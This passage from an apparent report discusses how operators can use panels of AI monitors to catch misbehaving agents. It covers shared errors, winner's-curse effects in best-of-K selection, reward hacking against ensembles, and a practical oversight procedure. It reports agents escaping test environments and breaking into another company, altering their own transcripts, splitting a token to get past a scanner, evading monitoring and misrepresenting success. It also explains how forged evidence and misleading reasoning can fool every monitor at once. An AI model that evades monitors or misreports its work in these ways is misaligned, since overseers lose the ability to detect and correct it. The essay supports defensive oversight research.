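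The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source. Wrong ranges for t and f also bias the estimate, and collecting more data without correcting them doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters most. At a failure rate of 1%, a small error in f distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in t.

This is a serious problem for monitoring. In the earlier example of a million cases, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 9,999 harmless cases and 90 bad ones. If the operator believed the rate was 1.01%, they would attribute every flag to false alarms and estimate a misbehaviour rate of zero.

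A random sample may also contain no misbehaviour, and then it gives no information about t. The range that Shen and colleagues calculate would run from 12.5% to 87.5%, which reflects only the method's starting assumption that every catch rate is equally likely. To narrow the range, the operator needs cases of misbehaviour from another source.

### Planted test cases

The operator can plant test cases, which are transcripts written or edited to contain misbehaviour, then run the whole panel on them and count how many every monitor passes. If every monitor passes the same 8 of 100 planted cases, the shared-miss rate on such cases is 8%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. This method needs no formula for combining error rates and works for panels of any size.

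OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with transcripts of this kind, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The results are informative only if the planted cases resemble real ones. In the example of 10,000 actions, the panel caught 80 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose the planted cases were easier to catch, and the panel caught 95% of them. The operator would then estimate a total of 80/0.95, or about 84, bad actions and conclude that the panel had missed 4, when it had missed 20.

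A high flag rate also doesn't guarantee that a person sees the case. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get through later filters to human reviewers. If monitors flag 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 70% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they read, people identify about half of all attacks. GovAI recommends that companies report the results for each stage and the delay before detection.

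OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI argues that this is weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if 40 of 100 bad transcripts are obvious, and both the employees and the monitor catch only those 40, the monitor will have flagged every transcript the employees flagged but missed the other 60.

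Real incidents are more realistic tests than planted ones, but they are few. Anthropic's wide scan had only four known incidents to find. Even if those four were a random sample of serious incidents, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic had found them in its own earlier searches, which were less likely to find incidents that are hard to detect by searching.

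## When a model is optimised against its monitors

Developers may train an AI model on its monitors' scores or release whichever version raises the fewest alarms. Either process favours outputs that the monitors score well, including bad outputs that they score well by mistake. Disagreement among the monitors may then become a weaker sign of hidden misbehaviour.

Central banks that respond to private inflation forecasts face a partly similar problem. Bernanke and Woodford (1997) found in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* that policies close to strict targeting of such forecasts are likely to have undesirable properties. If forecasters expect the bank to correct any problem, they will forecast inflation at the target, and their forecasts will no longer show the bank what needs correcting.

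### Choosing the best of K outputs

In the simplest form of optimisation, a model writes K answers to one prompt, a panel of judges scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest average score. Most research is on judges that score quality, so higher is better. When judges score suspicion instead, the developer keeps the answer with the lowest average, which favours outputs that look more harmless than they are.

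The highest-scoring candidate's score is too high on average, even if the judges' errors average zero on every candidate. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) gives a short proof.

1. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate.
2. That candidate's score equals its true quality on average, so the winning score is on average at least the quality of the best candidate.
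3. The winner's true quality can't exceed that of the best candidate, so on average the winning score is at least the winner's true quality.

In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders who each estimate the value of the same item and bid that estimate. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

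Scoring the winning answer again removes any inflation in its score that came from luck in a single run, but not errors the judges make every time they read that answer.

With a panel, averaging reduces the individual errors before selection takes place, so more of what selection can exploit is shared. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across candidates, and each judge's error also has a variance of 1, half of it shared. If everything is normally distributed and the developer picks the best of 32 candidates, the winner looks like this on average:

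| Judges | True quality | Error in its score | Shared part | Individual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

Adding judges produces a better winner and a smaller total error. But the shared error in the winner's score rises from 0.73 to 0.84, because with less individual noise, selection depends more on everything else in the score, including the shared error.

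Disagreement among the monitors does not reveal this. In the example, disagreement depends on how the judges' individual errors differ from their average error, and those differences are unrelated to the average score. The expected disagreement among four judges is 0.375 for both the winner and a candidate picked at random. Limiting scores to a range from 0 to 1 could make the problem worse, because if selection favours outputs that every monitor scores near zero, the scores can differ only slightly.

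### A limit on the winner's error

Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much selection can exaggerate the winner's score. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, then

expected error of the winner ≤ √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. It leaves out any bias that raises every candidate's score equally, since that doesn't affect which one wins. The proof bounds the largest error among the K candidates:

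1. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all the candidates.
2. Each term in the sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2), so the whole sum averages at most K × exp(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K/v), which gives the formula.

For 32 candidates and one judge with an error variance of 1, the limit is 2.63. Averaging the scores of four such judges, with an error correlation of 0.5, reduces the error variance to 0.625 and the limit to 2.08. A developer with one judge could get the same reduction by choosing from about 9 candidates instead of 32. Even an unlimited number of such judges would lower the limit only to 1.86. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the limit.

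The limit grows slowly with K, rising by only 41% when the number of candidates goes from 32 to 1,024. This offers little reassurance when developers train a model on the scores, because training changes the kinds of output the model produces. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. They warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the model towards outputs that the judges score inaccurately.

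### Tests of the limit

Afrin and Shihab first simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates. The winner's average error never exceeded 56% of the limit. The simulated errors followed the theory's assumptions, so this result confirms the formula and the code but can't show that real judges' errors follow those assumptions too.

A small language model then wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. Five reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer, scored the answers. The table shows how often different ways of combining the five scores picked a correct answer.

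| Rule | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared errors | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Average weighted by how the errors vary together | 13 |

No rule was reliably better or worse than the plain average, but the test could only have detected large differences because just 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average and made the winners' scores less exaggerated.

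A larger panel can reduce exaggeration without improving the choice of answers by as much. In a separate comparison, which measured quality with a reward model from outside the panel, going from one judge to four cut the exaggeration by 33% for one generating model and 46% for another, but cut the shortfall from the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. These figures are only descriptive because each panel size used particular judges, so the effect of adding judges can't be separated from the effect of which judges were added.

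Choosing a measure of quality is also a problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that if researchers use one stronger judge in place of the truth, they cannot distinguish that judge's random errors from errors shared by the whole panel. They also found that two such judges' scores on open-ended prompts were negatively correlated (−0.21).

Afrin and Shihab also designed a certificate, which uses a sample of answers of known quality to guarantee a maximum error for the winner. It was uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, so the guaranteed maximum was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs, far more than an operator with a handful of confirmed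 incidents could collect.

A last experiment tested disagreement as a way to choose training examples. In all three runs, models trained on prompts that divided the judges scored slightly higher than models trained on random prompts (by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002). The 95% range for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069, so the result neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out.

### Ensembles of reward models

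Researchers have studied optimisation against panels longest in chatbot training, where developers reward the chatbot for outputs that a reward model scores highly. The chatbot may learn to raise the score without improving the output, which is a form of reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models is meant to make this harder.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they always knew the true score. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some tests flipped 25% of those preferences to imitate disagreement among people. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

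In tests that picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 75% with the flipped preferences. With those preferences, the plain average eventually began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the two cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, where the model itself changes, the cautious rules reduced this decline. Stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model, one twentieth of the penalty that a single reward model needed.

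*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. In one test, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and 90% for one whose members were trained separately from the start. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. These results fit Afrin and Shihab's null result better than Coste and colleagues' findings.

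The study also identified five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles didn't prevent, because every member rewarded them. For example, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training on an ensemble's scores, about 50% of the model's answers were. Training also doubled the length of summaries, amplifying people's slight preference for longer ones. Coste and colleagues' randomly flipped preferences don't favour any feature in this way, which may be one reason their results were better.

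When a model was trained against only one reward model, different reward models came to rank its outputs differently, especially if their initial training had been separate. This disagreement was a real sign that the model was exploiting the reward model used in training. When a model was trained against a whole ensemble, the hacks that survived were ones on which the ensemble's members agreed. What disagreement reveals therefore depends partly on whether the monitors that disagree also supplied the training scores.

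### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work explains why larger ensembles don't solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers reward models drawn independently from the same process. It proves that as an ensemble of them grows, training on its average score gives results closer to training on what the members' scores have in common. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the scores share a bias, a larger ensemble only makes the trained model fit that bias more exactly.

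*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this kind of failure in a panel of different models. A small model learned to solve mathematics problems from a reward based on whether an evaluator judged its answers correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators from different developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found kinds of wrong solution that most of the evaluators accepted.

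Giving the evaluator a few known answers helped far more than adding evaluators. When the researchers supplied the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is encouraging for operators who have some confirmed cases, although misbehaviour is much harder to confirm than a mathematics answer.

High agreement on ordinary cases doesn't show that a panel will remain reliable when its scores are used to select answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that selection depends on how well a judge separates candidates for the same prompt. In its example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same top score leaves the choice to chance, and the expected quality is 0.74. Such a judge could still look accurate across many prompts if it could tell easy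 prompts from hard ones.

### Rewarding agreement itself

Some training methods have a model answer the same question many times and reward the answers that match the majority. The agreement is among one model's answers rather than among monitors, but it shows what can happen when agreement becomes the goal. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward pushes the model towards whichever answer it already favours, whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that the majority's share of the answers grew much faster under this kind of reward than in training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

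*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, after 846 training steps, correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

Majority rewards can also work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority rewards changed a model in almost the same direction as rewards based on true answers, even though 7.5% of the majority rewards were wrong. The errors on different questions had little in common, so their effects mostly cancelled out. Of 66 hard problems on which the majority was wrong at first, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. These gains came much earlier in training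 than the collapse at step 846, so the findings are compatible. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes training that first improves a model and later makes it worse.

The difference between shared and individual error applies across training examples as well as across judges. The model can learn from a mistake that recurs on many examples, whereas errors that push it in unrelated directions largely cancel.

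### Errors from a common input

*No One Monitor Fits All* found that an agent's reasoning can mislead the judges who read it. The best strategy on average was a blind debate, in which other models argue about the case and the judge reads their arguments but not the transcript. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's chance of ranking a bad case above a harmless one by 31 percentage points, though GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript directly. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that current monitors often do better with less information about the agent.

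It is reasonable to infer that the same reasoning would mislead several monitors at once. Optimisation would increase the risk, because any change in the agent's reasoning that makes one monitor less likely to flag the agent could have the same effect on the others.

### Should training penalise disagreement?

Penalising disagreement stops a model from being rewarded for one judge's mistake. Suppose five judges score three outputs, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

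| Output | Scores | Average | Average minus half the variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | Four of 0.4, one of 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| C | Five of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The plain average ranks B above A because of one judge's error, while the other two rules correctly rank A above B. But once C is available, all three rules rank it first, although it is the worst option.

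Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are all versions of one formula for how low the true reward could plausibly be, given the spread of the judges' scores. The plain average is not pessimistic at all, the lowest score is the most pessimistic, and the variance penalty is in between. They stress that the penalty is useful only if the spread reflects real uncertainty. A small panel also gives a poor estimate of the spread. With five judges, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

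The penalty could also weaken disagreement as a warning. Suppose a model produces 1,000 bad outputs a month, of which 600 split the panel and 400 pass unanimously. Training with the penalty might have either of these effects:

| | Before training | Split cases fall by 90% | Unanimous misses also rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that split the panel | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Bad outputs that pass unanimously | 400 | 400 | 700 |
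| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 760 |
| Share that disagreement can reveal | 60% | 13% | 8% |

The penalty improves the model's behaviour in both cases. But an operator who judged progress by the number of split cases would see a 90% improvement, when the true improvement was 54% or 24%. The remaining bad outputs would also be harder to find.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Coste and colleagues showed that a penalty can limit reward hacking, and *Helping or Herding?* showed that errors shared by a whole ensemble survive training. The majority-reward studies showed that a model can learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. But it is an inference that penalising disagreement among monitors would leave mostly misbehaviour that they all miss. None of these studies trained an agent with such a penalty and then checked whether disagreement still revealed its misbehaviour.

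The evidence that a disagreement penalty works better than a plain average of the monitors' scores is mixed. The penalty therefore makes most sense when the operator has another way to find misbehaviour, and least sense when people use the same panel's disagreement to choose which cases to review. To test the penalty directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with it and one without, and have people label a random sample of outputs from each. They could then compare how many bad outputs each copy produced and what share of those the monitors still disagreed on.

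## Building an oversight system that uses disagreement

An operator can turn these findings into an eight-step procedure. Each step has a drawback and can stop working without anyone noticing, so the table includes a warning sign for each.

| Step | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that monitors cover every agent | Engineering time to connect each system | Computing records show agent sessions that no monitor scored |
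| 2. Choose monitors that differ in evidence and method | Access to logs and other records | Most misses that audits find involve the same missing evidence |
| 3. Collect first verdicts separately | A short delay before monitors can confer | Disagreement falls, but audits find as many mistakes as before |
| 4. Record suspicion, confidence and disagreement | A few extra calls per case | Monitors are as confident when wrong as when right |
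| 5. Adjust for changes in the panel and for lasting habits | Rerunning a fixed set of transcripts | The panel's figures jump on the day a monitor changes |
| 6. Estimate shared error | Reviewers' time and planted cases | New audits find more misses than the estimate implies |
| 7. Match the response to the situation | Reviews and delayed work | Reviewers find no more misbehaviour than in a random sample |
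| 8. Start the estimate again after a change | Extra audits and tighter limits on agents | Nobody knows which versions the audits covered |

### Cover every agent and vary the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the monitor wasn't running, so there were no scores to compare. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test six claims inside AI companies, the first of which is about monitoring coverage.

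Once every agent has monitors, the designer must decide what those monitors read. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small models from four families decide whether to approve payments. Each model checked the payment against one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. Every attack that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read that source. Frontier models showed the same pattern.

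Zanolini therefore proposes approving a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two sources between them. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which was equally safe, blocked 7.4%.

Suppose, for example, that a forged invoice can fool all four monitors that read invoices. To block it, a rule that counts votes must require at least five approvals. If someone then plants a note that persuades eight monitors to reject a genuine payment, leaving only four approvals, the payment fails. The two-source rule would allow the genuine payment if those four monitors had read different sources, and would still stop the forgery.

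The two-source rule can also fail. One planted note led so many monitors to reject a correct payment that all the remaining approvals came from monitors that had read a single source. Adding a conventional program that checks the payment's details against the records prevented this failure in every attack Zanolini measured, because persuasive text doesn't affect the program. The results apply to actions that independent records can confirm.

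Much of what an AI agent does leaves records. One monitor could read the transcript, another the network traffic and a third the files the agent changed. At least one monitor should read a record the agent can't edit. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. Henry notes that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small, successful alterations.

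Monitors can differ in method as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that uses no language model. The monitor withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool results. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 33.5% of tasks and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut the share to about 37%, so the rules helped a little, and they take only about 7 millionths of a second per transcript.

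Choosing monitors from different makers matters less, because mixing model families has usually reduced error correlations only slightly. But it can prevent a whole panel from refusing a task. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), two of the AI auditors, Fable 5 and Opus 5, both from Anthropic, refused to label transcripts of misbehaviour. An operator should record a refusal as a missing verdict rather than as a middling score.

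### Separate verdicts and three numbers

Each monitor should give its first verdict before it sees the others'. Otherwise, agreement may only mean that the monitors copied one another. The monitors can confer afterwards, as long as the operator keeps the first verdicts.

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) makes a similar argument for recording an agent's work before anyone corrects it. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the finished work will trust the agent too much, and may not notice if the agent gets worse.

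For each case, the operator should record the panel's average suspicion, each monitor's own confidence and the disagreement among the monitors. Combining these into one risk score can make it harder to tell what to do next. Suppose five monitors all give a transcript a suspicion score of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and disagreement is zero. If each puts the plausible range at 0.1 to 0.9, they probably lack evidence, and a fuller record might help. If each puts it at 0.45 to 0.55, the evidence may be clear but the rule ambiguous.

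The operator needs to measure confidence separately from the suspicion scores, because on a yes-or-no question the average score and the disagreement already determine the average variance that the scores imply. The operator can ask each monitor for a range, or measure how much its score changes when the prompt changes. Either measure needs testing on labelled cases, because stated confidence can be badly wrong, as it was in Lail's test with imaginary dice.

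Confidence is also partly a habit. Boero and colleagues ranked British forecasters by the uncertainty they stated in each survey and found that the order was fairly stable, scoring 0.40 to 0.47 on a scale from random to identical. The ranking was also nearly the same for inflation as for growth. Forecasters who were habitually unsure were no more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest. If monitors are similar, correcting a monitor's strictness won't correct its confidence, so the operator should compare each confidence rating with that monitor's usual level.

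### Comparing one period with another

Economists have several ways to avoid mistaking a change in the panel of forecasters for a change in the economy. For example, Boero and colleagues recommend comparing two surveys using only the forecasters who answered both, because panels are small and their members differ a lot.

Replacing a monitor can change a panel's average suspicion score even if the agents behave exactly as before. Suppose five monitors' average scores in October are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.34, and in November the operator replaces the monitor averaging 0.34 with one that averages 0.12. The panel's average falls from 0.16 to 0.116, but the average for the four monitors present in both months stays at 0.115.

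A monitor can also change while keeping the same name. One forecaster in the Bank of England's survey reported the highest uncertainty in the panel for ten surveys in a row, missed the November 2008 survey, and then returned with lower uncertainty and rounded differently. Boero and colleagues suspect that the institution had changed its staff, models or methods. A company that provides a monitor online could likewise update the model. The operator should treat each version as a new panel member, and should regularly run every monitor on a fixed set of transcripts to check whether its scores have shifted, which would mean the monitor has changed.

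The operator can also use the fixed set to adjust for some monitors being consistently stricter than others, by converting each monitor's scores to percentiles. The set should include several kinds of task, because a monitor may be strict about network access but lenient about deleting files.

Boero and colleagues measure disagreement as half the gap between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the forecasts. For a normal distribution, this equals the standard deviation, but it is much less affected by a single extreme forecast, so it works well for tracking disagreement over time.

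A measure of disagreement that resists outliers can be a poor choice for deciding about an individual case. If four monitors give 0.1 and one gives 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.32, but the resistant measure is only about 0.14 and the interquartile range is zero. An economist may want to ignore one strange forecast, but the outlying monitor could be the only one that detected the misbehaviour, so the operator should also record the highest score and which monitor gave it.

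### Adding the error that monitors share

Disagreement leaves out shared error. Lahiri and Sheng's remedy is to estimate the shared part from the panel's recent mistakes and add it to current disagreement. For a panel of N monitors, the calculation is:

shared part = average squared error of the panel's mean score in recent audits − average disagreement in those audits/N

uncertainty about a new case = disagreement on that case + shared part

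Disagreement here is the sum of the monitors' squared differences from their mean score, divided by N − 1, where N is the number of monitors. Suppose that in recent audits the mean score of five monitors had an average squared error of 0.050, and their average disagreement was 0.020. A fifth of that disagreement, 0.004, contributes to the mean score's error, so the error the monitors share is 0.050 − 0.004 = 0.046. The uncertainty of a typical monitor's score on a new case is this shared error plus the disagreement on that case, which is 0.076 if the disagreement is 0.030, and 0.046 rather than zero if all five agree. An operator who acts on the mean score should add only a fifth of the disagreement, which gives 0.052 when the disagreement is 0.030.

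Audited cases need weights because reviewers see far more splits than agreed passes. If the operator reviews every split but only 20 of 9,420 agreed passes, each audited pass should count 471 times. Without weights, an estimate of the panel's overall performance would mostly reflect its performance on splits.

The operator should also keep a separate estimate for confirmed and planted cases of misbehaviour, since rare misses barely affect the overall average.

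### When past mistakes stop being a guide

This remedy assumes that the panel's next mistakes will resemble its recent ones. A new agent model can make that assumption false even if the monitors stay the same. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If several monitors rely on written reasoning, they could all start missing more misbehaviour at once without disagreeing more often.

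The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracked properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). An estimate from six months ago may therefore be too optimistic even without a sudden change.

Other changes that should trigger a new estimate include an updated monitor, a new tool or permission, a new kind of task, and training that rewards agents for low suspicion scores. Rerunning a monitor on old transcripts will show whether it has changed, but checking whether a new agent is harder to monitor requires transcripts from that agent.

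In Azevedo's model of how old evidence loses value, the estimate of an agent's success rate settles at a weighted average of its true rate and a starting assumption. The true rate is weighted by how fast new observations arrive, and the starting assumption by how fast old ones expire. If the true rate is 80%, the starting assumption is 50% and new observations arrive five times as fast as old ones expire, the estimate settles at 75%. If the two speeds are equal, it settles at 65%. Observations expire quickly in a system that changes often, so the starting assumption matters a lot and a cautious one is safer. After a change, and until new audits provide a better figure, an operator could use the highest shared-miss rate that followed any earlier change.

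### Responding to four situations

The operator needs a working definition of familiar conditions. One option is to treat conditions as new until 300 independent audits of agreed passes, all done since the last relevant change, have found no misses. That result would give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of agreed passes are bad.

| Situation | Immediate response | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
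| Agreed alarm | Pause the agent and block the action | A reviewer confirms the alarm or releases the work |
| Split | Hold any action that nobody could undo | Rerun the monitors, add evidence, then send unresolved cases to a reviewer |
| Agreed pass, familiar conditions | Let the agent continue | Audit a small random sample |
| Agreed pass, new conditions | Let the agent continue with fewer permissions | Audit a larger sample and plant cases of the new kind |

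A human still needs to check an alarm that several monitors agree on, because monitors can share false alarms. In Zanolini's tests, a fake security notice in an agent's explanation of a correct payment could make small models from every family reject the payment. The notice worked across families because every monitor read the explanation, and hiding the explanation from the monitors removed nearly all of the effect.

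When monitors disagree, the operator should look at what each one read as well as how many voted each way. If four monitors read the transcript and pass it, while one reads the network traffic and raises an alarm, the vote is 4 to 1, but the two sources of evidence are evenly divided. A reviewer should see that case before one in which two similar monitors disagree slightly about the same transcript. When a rerun or extra evidence turns a split into a unanimous pass, the operator should still send a few of these cases to reviewers, because the new evidence might have misled every monitor.

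When the monitors agree on a pass, their scores look the same in familiar and new conditions, so the operator can't use the scores to choose a response. To tell these conditions apart, the operator needs a record of the agent version, monitor versions, tools and kinds of task that the audits covered. Restricting permissions in new conditions will slow useful work, but it limits the harm from misses that nobody has had time to measure. For example, an agent could keep reading files and running tests but need approval to upload anything.

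### Spending 600 reviews

In the earlier example, 10,000 actions include 100 bad ones, and the panel catches 80 of them through alarms and splits. This 1% base rate is invented, but real rates can be similar. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success occurred in about 2% of sessions each. A session contains many actions, so the rate per action is probably lower.

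Suppose the operator can review 600 actions a week. Checking every alarm and split takes 580 reviews, which leaves 20 for random audits of the 9,420 actions that every monitor passed. Those actions include the other 20 bad ones, so the audits would find an average of 20 × 20/9,420 ≈ 0.04 bad actions a week. If later weeks were similar, the audits would find one of these bad actions about every 24 weeks.

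The operator could instead do 300 random audits by reviewing fewer of the splits in which only a minority of monitors raised an alarm. The operator would review 120 of these 400 splits and find, on average, 3 of the 10 bad actions they contain. The operator would still review all 100 unanimous alarms and all 80 splits in which most monitors raised an alarm.

| | 580 alarms and splits, 20 audits | 300 alarms and splits, 300 audits |
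|---|---|---|
| Bad actions found through alarms and splits | 80 | 73 |
| Bad actions found through random audits | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Upper limit on bad passes if the audits find none | 13.9% | 1.0% |

Moving 280 reviews to random audits means the operator catches about six fewer bad actions per week but learns much sooner whether the panel is missing a lot of misbehaviour. The operator can learn almost nothing from 20 clean audits alone, because an upper limit of 13.9% would allow about 1,300 bad actions among the agreed passes.

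In familiar conditions, the operator can use the first plan and add up audits over time. At 20 audits a week, the operator reaches the same 300 in fifteen weeks, as long as nothing important changes during that time. With a new model or task, the second plan is better, because the old audits no longer count and the operator can't wait fifteen weeks for new ones.

### What 200 planted cases can show

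Planted cases use none of the 600 reviews, because the operator already knows that they contain misbehaviour. The main cost is writing realistic ones. Suppose every monitor passes the same 40 of 200 planted cases, so the shared-miss rate is 20%. The standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.028

A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, or just under 6 percentage points. The true rate on cases like these is therefore probably between 14% and 26%. With 50 planted cases, the margin would be 11 points, and narrowing it to 3 points would take about 700 cases.

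If the same 20% miss rate applied to real misbehaviour, the operator could estimate how many bad actions the panel missed. A panel that caught 80 would have missed about 80 × 0.2/0.8 = 20, with a range of about 13 to 28. Twenty random audits would give a less precise estimate.

The margin of 6 points applies only to misbehaviour like the planted cases, because it measures only the chance variation in drawing 200 cases from one source. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. For a panel that caught 80 bad actions, a miss rate of 0.2% would mean it missed less than one, and a rate of 23% would mean it missed about 24.

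Planted cases also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's agent, for example, split an authentication token to get past a scanner, and an operator who hadn't considered that possibility wouldn't have planted a case of it. Random audits can find unfamiliar kinds, though slowly and only if the reviewer recognises them. When an audit or incident reveals a new kind, the operator can plant variations of it.

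Some planted cases should stay hidden from the people who improve the monitors. Otherwise, they may tune the monitors to those particular cases, and the measured miss rate will fall by more than the real one. Even after testing, counts of detected misbehaviour are minimums. AISI estimated how often its monitor for cheating missed known examples, and still treated the number of attempts detected as a lower bound.

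### What laboratories and public bodies do

Laboratories and public bodies mostly describe combining different safeguards, rather than using panels of monitors that vote. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and other organisations, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside existing safety methods. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another, in addition to ordinary security or network monitoring.

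Designs that combine several AI monitors rarely give them different evidence. Zanolini reviewed published designs and found that each monitor usually sees the agent's whole record, and the system then combines their scores. Only one of them gave its monitors different sources.

Anthropic has added a layer in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. However, the layer is meant to detect misuse by people, so these figures don't measure how well a model would report its own misbehaviour.

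Text-based monitors could all miss misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. This is a reason to add a monitor of the model's internal activity to a panel, since it could provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on detecting such misalignment. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activity had become more urgent, because reading a model's outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems in future.

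Outside checks are also beginning. monika_j and Hobbhahn write that AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. They propose that outsiders test whether the monitors are trustworthy as well as capable, and their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing measures of how well it oversees its agents' actions, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

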